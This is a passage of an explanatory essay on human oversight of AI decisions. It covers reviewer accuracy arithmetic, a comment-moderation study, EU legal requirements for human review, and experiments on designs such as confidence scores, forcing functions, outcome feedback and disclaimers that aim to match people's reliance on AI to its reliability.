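The AI systems in these experiments are at least three years old. Newer systems are more accurate at many tasks, which probably moves more of those tasks from the third row of the table to the fourth. Among later experiments, the loan study by He and colleagues fits the older pattern, since none of its five groups matched the AI's 70%.

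A more accurate AI is also harder to supervise, because a reviewer who has to overrule more wrong answers than right ones has fewer wrong ones to find. Imagine a good reviewer who catches half of the AI's mistakes. The table gives the share of the AI's right answers that she can wrongly overrule before she does more harm than good:

| AI's accuracy | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes she catches | Right answers she can afford to overrule |
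|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 270 | 135 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers would improve the results of the AI in the first row but worsen those of the AI in the last row, where she would correct five mistakes and introduce about 50.

Average accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, which is often false. If missing a tumour does 20 times as much harm as a needless follow-up scan, a reviewer who catches five tumours the AI missed does more good than harm as long as she orders fewer than 100 needless scans. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved to prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Somebody still has to check that people do prevent those errors, because average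 accuracy won't show it.

### Moderators, users and an AI on the same comments

Content moderation often has no agreed right answer, so accuracy is difficult to calculate. Barnoy compared three judgments of the same ten real comments from AOL's news site, two each of violence, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual content and personal attacks. OpenWeb, which runs the comment section, uses an AI that either publishes a comment immediately or holds it for approval. In both cases, a paid moderator then reviews the comment and makes the final decision.

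| | Moderator approved | Moderator blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AI published | 4 | 3 |
| AI held | 1 | 2 |

The AI and the moderators agreed on six of the ten comments. Given how often each published comments, they would have agreed on about five by chance. This suggests that the moderators weren't just confirming the AI's decisions. But the ten comments were chosen as typical violations, so they don't show how often moderators overrule the AI on an ordinary day, when most comments are harmless and attention wanders. A drawback of this arrangement is that readers could see three comments the AI had published until moderators blocked them.

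OpenWeb also asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up, which produced 8,588 decisions. Users left the comments up 66% of the time, compared with about 70% for the AI and 50% for the moderators. They agreed with the AI in 64.7% of decisions and with the moderators in 54.3%. Much of this agreement comes from general leniency, because two judges who both leave most comments up will often agree by chance. At these rates, chance alone would produce 56% agreement with the AI and 50% with the moderators, so users agreed with the moderators only slightly more often than chance would predict.

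The users' reasons suggest that they often saw the same problem as the moderators but disagreed about whether it justified removal. In 34.8% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users said that it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. In another 38.2%, they said it wasn't toxic. Users saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey, although Barnoy analysed the data independently.

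The moderators presumably improved the AI's decisions by the publisher's standards, since enforcing those standards is their job. By the standards of most users, they made three of the four disputed decisions worse. Two of these were clear cases, and in the third, a narrower one, 58% of users would have published a comment containing hate speech that the moderator blocked. Users split almost evenly on the fourth. Barnoy doesn't treat the AI, the moderators or the users as the correct standard. *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of the study, proposes that the AI sort comments, professionals decide with the rules and risks in mind, and users show what the community will tolerate.

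Readers may respond well to a system that combines AI and human moderation. Rajadesingan (2026), in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, found that prolific commenters became more active under AI-assisted moderation and that the share of moderately active commenters rose, with no loss in the overall quality of published comments. These findings are associations, and they don't separate the AI's contribution from the human one.

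### What European law requires

Three European laws require human involvement, at different points in the process:

| Rule | Where it applies | What the human must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions made solely by automation that have legal or similarly serious effects | Step in when the affected person asks | Since May 2018 |
| Article 20, Digital Services Act | Complaints about a platform's moderation decisions | Supervise the outcome of each complaint | For all but small platforms since February 2024 |
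| Article 14, AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Monitor the system and be able to overrule or stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

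The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to escape it by paying someone to click "approve". EU data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

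The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal in March, and its *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among member states dropped the idea. Member states agreed a common position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing rule still stands.

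For a removed post, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act matters more. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and platforms can't rely on automated means alone. Article 20 doesn't require a person to look at the original removal, so the law lets platforms use the third arrangement, in which mistakes stand unless somebody objects.

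The AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine as high-risk, but not ordinary content moderation. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must make effective human oversight possible. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

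A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration and border control. If each person would miss 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. The second check adds much less if the AI's match misleads both people in the same way.

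Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places the duty to enable this awareness on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn loan officers not to trust the system too much, but the bank that employs them decides how long they have for each application. The paper also argues that the duty would be hard to enforce, since awareness is hard to observe from outside.

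The rule isn't yet in force. The whole AI Act was originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance.

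Systems already in use before those dates fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore run an old credit model for years without having to meet Article 14.

### The objection that oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they may do more harm than good. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect, because they fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place but makes it look safe, so agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor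 can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

The patient survey gives some support to the claim about false security. Trust rose by more than 30 percentage points when a human review was mentioned but not described. If officials and the public react the same way, an agency can win acceptance for a poor system by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer achieves nothing.

The meta-analysis fits Green's argument about human ability less well. Green is most worried about faulty algorithms, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on an AI that was weaker than they were. That evidence suggests that oversight works best when the AI is poor, which is when people need it.

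I think Green's argument still holds against this reply, but more narrowly. The people in the experiments could compare each answer with their own judgment of the case. But a fraud detection system that singles out one neighbourhood may produce cases that each look reasonable, and an official who sees them one at a time can't notice the pattern. Even an excellent official can't fix a system whose purpose is wrong. These are faults in the decision to use the system, and Green wants institutions to address them when they make that decision. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review both before the system went into use.

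Defenders of oversight can also say that it has purposes besides accuracy. A named official gives the affected person someone to argue with and a court someone to question. This is a fair point, and it fits the patients who wanted human review despite calling AI always accurate. But the official helps only if she has the power, time and information to change the outcome. Otherwise she is held responsible for decisions she didn't really make, which is the shift of blame that Green describes.

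Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone tests the overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests for the AI Act that range from checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "stop" button and that staff attended a training course, but only an experiment can show whether staff press the button when they should.

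A bank could run a simple version of this experiment by slipping 40 applications with known wrong recommendations into its loan officers' normal work. If the officers caught 20, the bank would know that they catch about half, give or take 15 percentage points. Waiting for the AI to make 40 mistakes on its own would take much longer. At a 1% error rate, it would take about 4,000 applications, and the bank might never learn which recommendations were wrong. The bank would also have to count how many correct recommendations the officers overruled, because an officer who overruled every recommendation would otherwise get a perfect score.

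## Designs that help trust follow reliability

If a bank's loan officers catch only half of the mistakes planted in an AI's recommendations to test them, the bank can change what the officers see or when they see it. It could add a confidence score, ask officers to decide before they see the recommendation, tell them later which decisions were right, or link each of the AI's claims to its evidence. Any of these might make officers reject more recommendations, but a design helps only if most of the additional rejections are of wrong recommendations. If the AI is right 80% of the time, there are four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the acceptance rate has to fall by more than four times as many percentage points for wrong recommendations as for right ones.

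### Confidence scores

A confidence score changes from case to case, so it could help people decide which of a model's answers to accept. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers. In each of 40 cases, participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. After each case, everyone learned whether they and the model had been right.

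People who saw the model's confidence scores switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores switched about equally often however confident it was. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to hand the case over without seeing the model's prediction. In Lee and See's terms, the scores improved the resolution of people's trust.

The scores were well calibrated, so the predictions that people accepted more often were mostly right. But below 80% confidence, people with and without scores behaved similarly. The scores seem to have done more to encourage people to accept good predictions than to discourage them from accepting doubtful ones.

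Final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, so relying on their own judgment when its confidence was low offered no advantage.

A made-up example shows why this matters. An AI finds half of the cases easy and half hard. Anna and Ben each follow it on the easy cases and trust themselves on the hard ones:

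| | AI | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone on the AI's easy cases | 95% | 76% | 60% |
| Accuracy alone on the AI's hard cases | 55% | 54% | 70% |
| Accuracy alone on all cases | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy when following the AI on its easy cases only | | 74.5% | 82.5% |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate overall and use the scores in the same way. Ben gains because he is good at the cases where the AI does poorly, while Anna would do slightly better by accepting every AI answer.

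Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage like Ben's. They used a model that wasn't given people's marital status and told participants so. This made no clear difference, perhaps because marital status improved the model's accuracy so little. In testing, the model was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it.

In a follow-up, nine people saw bars showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, but no confidence score. Like people who had seen only the prediction, they switched to the model's prediction about equally often however confident the model was, and their final accuracy was no better. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit.

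### Adjusting the number people see

Even an accurate score can mislead people who misread probabilities. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A common formula for the weight people give to a stated probability p is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

γ sets the strength of the distortion, and a value of 1 means there is none. At γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%.

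In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) adjusted the displayed probabilities to reverse this distortion, so that users would perceive the model's actual estimate. Under their formula, an estimated 80% chance of rain is displayed as about 94%, and a 20% chance as about 13%.

Two experiments tested the correction. In one, 150 online workers each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's estimated probability that the borrower would repay. Participants learned the outcome of each case and then rated their trust in the model. Some saw the model's original probabilities, while others saw calibrated ones, with or without the correction.

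Calibration alone cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from 6 to less than 1 for loans. People's decisions followed the calibrated probabilities no more closely than the original ones, which is unsurprising because few people could notice a 9-point gap from 20 cases. When the researchers added the correction to the calibrated probabilities, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely in both experiments. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between these versions.

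Nizri and colleagues didn't report acceptance of wrong predictions separately, so closer agreement with the predictions doesn't show that people made better decisions. The correction also pushes the displayed numbers towards 0 and 100, and this wider spread alone may make people's ratings follow the numbers more closely.

The correction also makes the display less accurate. A couple planning an outdoor wedding would see a 13% chance of rain when the model's estimate is 20%. If they read probabilities as most people supposedly do, they will react to it as they should to 20%. If they take the number literally, they will underestimate the risk. The value of γ is an average, so it will be wrong for many users.

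Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI overstated its confidence. Like a persuasive explanation, overstated confidence can help only if the AI is right often enough.

### Making people think first

Some designs interrupt people before they can simply accept the AI's answer. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions, and hospitals have used them as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with a simulated AI that gave advice about food. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

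The three forcing designs were:

- people chose an ingredient alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. A third group had no AI. The study had 199 participants, and each tried two designs.

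| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging by the table, this is probably because people did slightly worse on the questions the AI got right, answering about 67% correctly instead of 72%. In 100 questions, they would get about five more right where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. The drop where the AI was right is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

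By this section's test, the forcing designs did slightly more good than harm, but they didn't remove overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups still chose the right ingredient much less often than people who had never seen a suggestion.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. The time and effort they require may differ a great deal. A 30-second wait on each of 400 posts would take three hours and 20 minutes of a moderator's shift. Deciding first also takes effort, though many experiments already require it, including the one by Zhang and colleagues.

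According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Across all participants, though, only the complexity rating was significantly worse, at 2.95 out of 5 instead of 2.64. Trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and willingness to use the system from 3.78 to 3.62, but both changes could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. Among people who enjoyed it more, overreliance fell from 77% to 57%, and trust and willingness to use the system also fell significantly. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance, and trust stayed at 3.93.

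The researchers conclude that forcing designs are more helpful to people who enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this varies by measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose the right ingredient rose by 21 points among people who enjoyed thinking and by 17 points among the others, both significant gains. The gap was clearer for the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. But the researchers tested each group separately, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't establish that the two gains differed.

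### Telling people the right answer afterwards

Outcome feedback tells people the right answer after each case. It could help them learn how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are, and which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave outcome feedback during the main task. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session without it.

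Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people and AI together with that of whichever was better alone. A positive number means that the combination did better:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

The brackets show the plausible range. Only the loss with explanations and no feedback is clearly different from zero. With explanations and feedback, the combination may have done better than either alone, but a loss is also possible. The difference between these two groups is 0.60, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

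This would make sense if feedback taught people how to use explanations. A loan officer who sees that the AI is often wrong when it relies heavily on an applicant's age could start to question those recommendations. Without feedback, she would still see that the AI relied on age but have no way to learn that those recommendations were often wrong.

But none of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so the better results in studies with feedback may have other causes. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without it. Of the 98 results with feedback, with or without explanations, 36 came from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. That makes it easier for the two to do better together. Berger and colleagues checked whether the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues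 had considered could explain the pattern. Its direction stayed the same, but with only 10 studies it is hard to separate one cause from another.

The nine participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had both explanations and feedback, but showed no sign of learning when to trust the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that combining the two does not guarantee a benefit.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, randomly varied both interpretability and outcome feedback. In two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after meeting at a speed-dating event. For each of 12 couples, two of them for practice, participants gave an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. Some also saw which facts most influenced the AI's estimates, either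 in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a final estimate of 50% gives a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 70%, which goes past the advice, gives 1.5, and one of 30%, which moves away from it, gives −0.5. Ahn and colleagues call this measure "behavioral trust", but it records what people do with the advice, which is reliance.

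Explanations did not reliably increase the weight people gave to the AI's advice. Feedback did, but it improved their accuracy very little. An exploratory analysis suggests that feedback led some people to go past the AI's estimate and others to move away from it. People who followed the AI and then learned that their first estimate was better gave its advice much less weight in later cases, and often went against it.

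One outcome is poor evidence of whether a probability estimate is accurate. If an AI correctly gives each of many couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three in ten will still say no, so a single "no" is not a good reason to lose trust in the AI.

Even with clear right and wrong answers, ten cases are too few to judge a system. An AI that is right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, while one that is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of getting seven or fewer. People would need many more cases to learn which kinds each system gets wrong. Ahn and colleagues' results therefore give little support to the idea that adding feedback to explanations improves decisions quickly, but they don't show what people could learn over months.

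Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback can hinder learning. Content moderators may have no agreed right answer to learn from.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

People who use a chatbot for research can check its answer against the sources, if they have time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made people more selective, but most participants never opened one. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does part of the checking. It splits a language model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. The user can see which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which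 of the papers' claims the answer left out.

In the study, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written about papers on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface that linked the model's answers to passages in the papers for the other.

| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
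| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and ease of use fell significantly with PaperTrail, but participants did not edit significantly more or less. They had been advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the researchers suggest that learning a new interface in that time may have left them with less attention for editing. In free comments, participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered.

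The measure of reliance can't show that people relied on the model despite distrusting it, because it counts how many words they changed, not whether they removed errors. If a draft says that a larger crew makes a mission cheaper and the paper says the opposite, changing one word corrects the mistake but lowers the reliance score by less than 0.01. Rewriting correct sentences in one's own style lowers it much more.

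The fall in trust is equally hard to judge. Lower trust was better calibrated if the drafts and answers contained many unsupported claims, but not if the interface often failed to find support that existed. Researchers could apply this section's test by planting a known number of errors in each draft, as Liu and colleagues did with their chatbot, and counting how many errors and how many correct statements people removed.

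### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) comes closest to applying the test directly, because it reports separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. In the study, 400 online workers answered two logic questions from American law school admissions tests and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o (a 2024 OpenAI model), and then answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right about half of the time.

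One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with coloured highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which option it supported.

On the logic questions, when the advice differed from people's first answers, they followed it at these rates:

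| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer reduced the use of wrong advice without also reducing the use of right advice. Highlighting reduced the use of wrong advice by 18 points and right advice by 14. Leaving out the answer reduced them by 19 and 8 points. At these rates, leaving out the answer would stop people from following more wrong advice than right advice as long as the AI was right in less than about 70% of disagreements. For highlighting, the limit would be about 56%. These limits are rough because the reductions for right advice could be due to chance.

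The disclaimer's benefit is also less certain than it looks. Bo and colleagues tested three designs on two tasks, and people became significantly better at telling right advice from wrong only with the disclaimer on the logic questions. With six comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The disclaimer had no clear benefit of this kind when people estimated the contents of the jars, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between designs.

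A warning at the bottom of the screen may also lose its effect once people get used to it. Participants saw it four times, while someone who uses a chatbot every day might see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues suggest that a warning might stay effective for longer if it appeared only when errors were especially likely.

The highlights had a different weakness, because a language model can give a word a low probability when several other words would do equally well. It may split probability between "shows" and "suggests" while giving every word of a false statement a high probability. The researchers did not tell participants how the system chose which words to highlight, and people may have taken the colours as marks of doubtful facts. Participants who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice did.

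In the jar task, the last design left out the final step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. These drops are nearly equal, which a good design should avoid. The cost-benefit account would predict this, since people who have to finish a calculation to get the advice may decide it isn't worth the effort.

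Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they judged the advice correctly. A design that relies on people to slow down when they feel unsure will miss many of these mistakes.

### Directing attention to likely mistakes

Designers could instead tell people in advance where the AI tends to fail. For example, a moderator who knew that the model misread sarcasm could read sarcastic posts more closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest describing these weak areas because people otherwise have to work them out from many separate confidence scores.

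Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues whose title reports that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a "dynamic control task". In such tasks, people keep adjusting a process as it changes. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how people would respond to correct and incorrect recommendations about separate cases, such as loan applications. A company also has to know its system's weaknesses before it can explain them.

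Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Their results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose an AI gets 25 of 100 cases wrong and has low confidence in 40 cases, including 20 of the 25 mistakes. Forcing people to think raises their accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right:

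| When people have to think first | Extra right answers where the AI is wrong | Right answers lost where the AI is right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 100 cases | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.0 |
| In the 40 low-confidence cases | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The selective version nearly triples the gain and leaves people undisturbed in 60 cases, but it adds no check on the AI's five confident mistakes. The estimate assumes people do as well on cases where the AI is unsure as they did on the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' study. If they resemble Zhang and colleagues' participants, who struggled with the same cases as the model, extra thought would help less.
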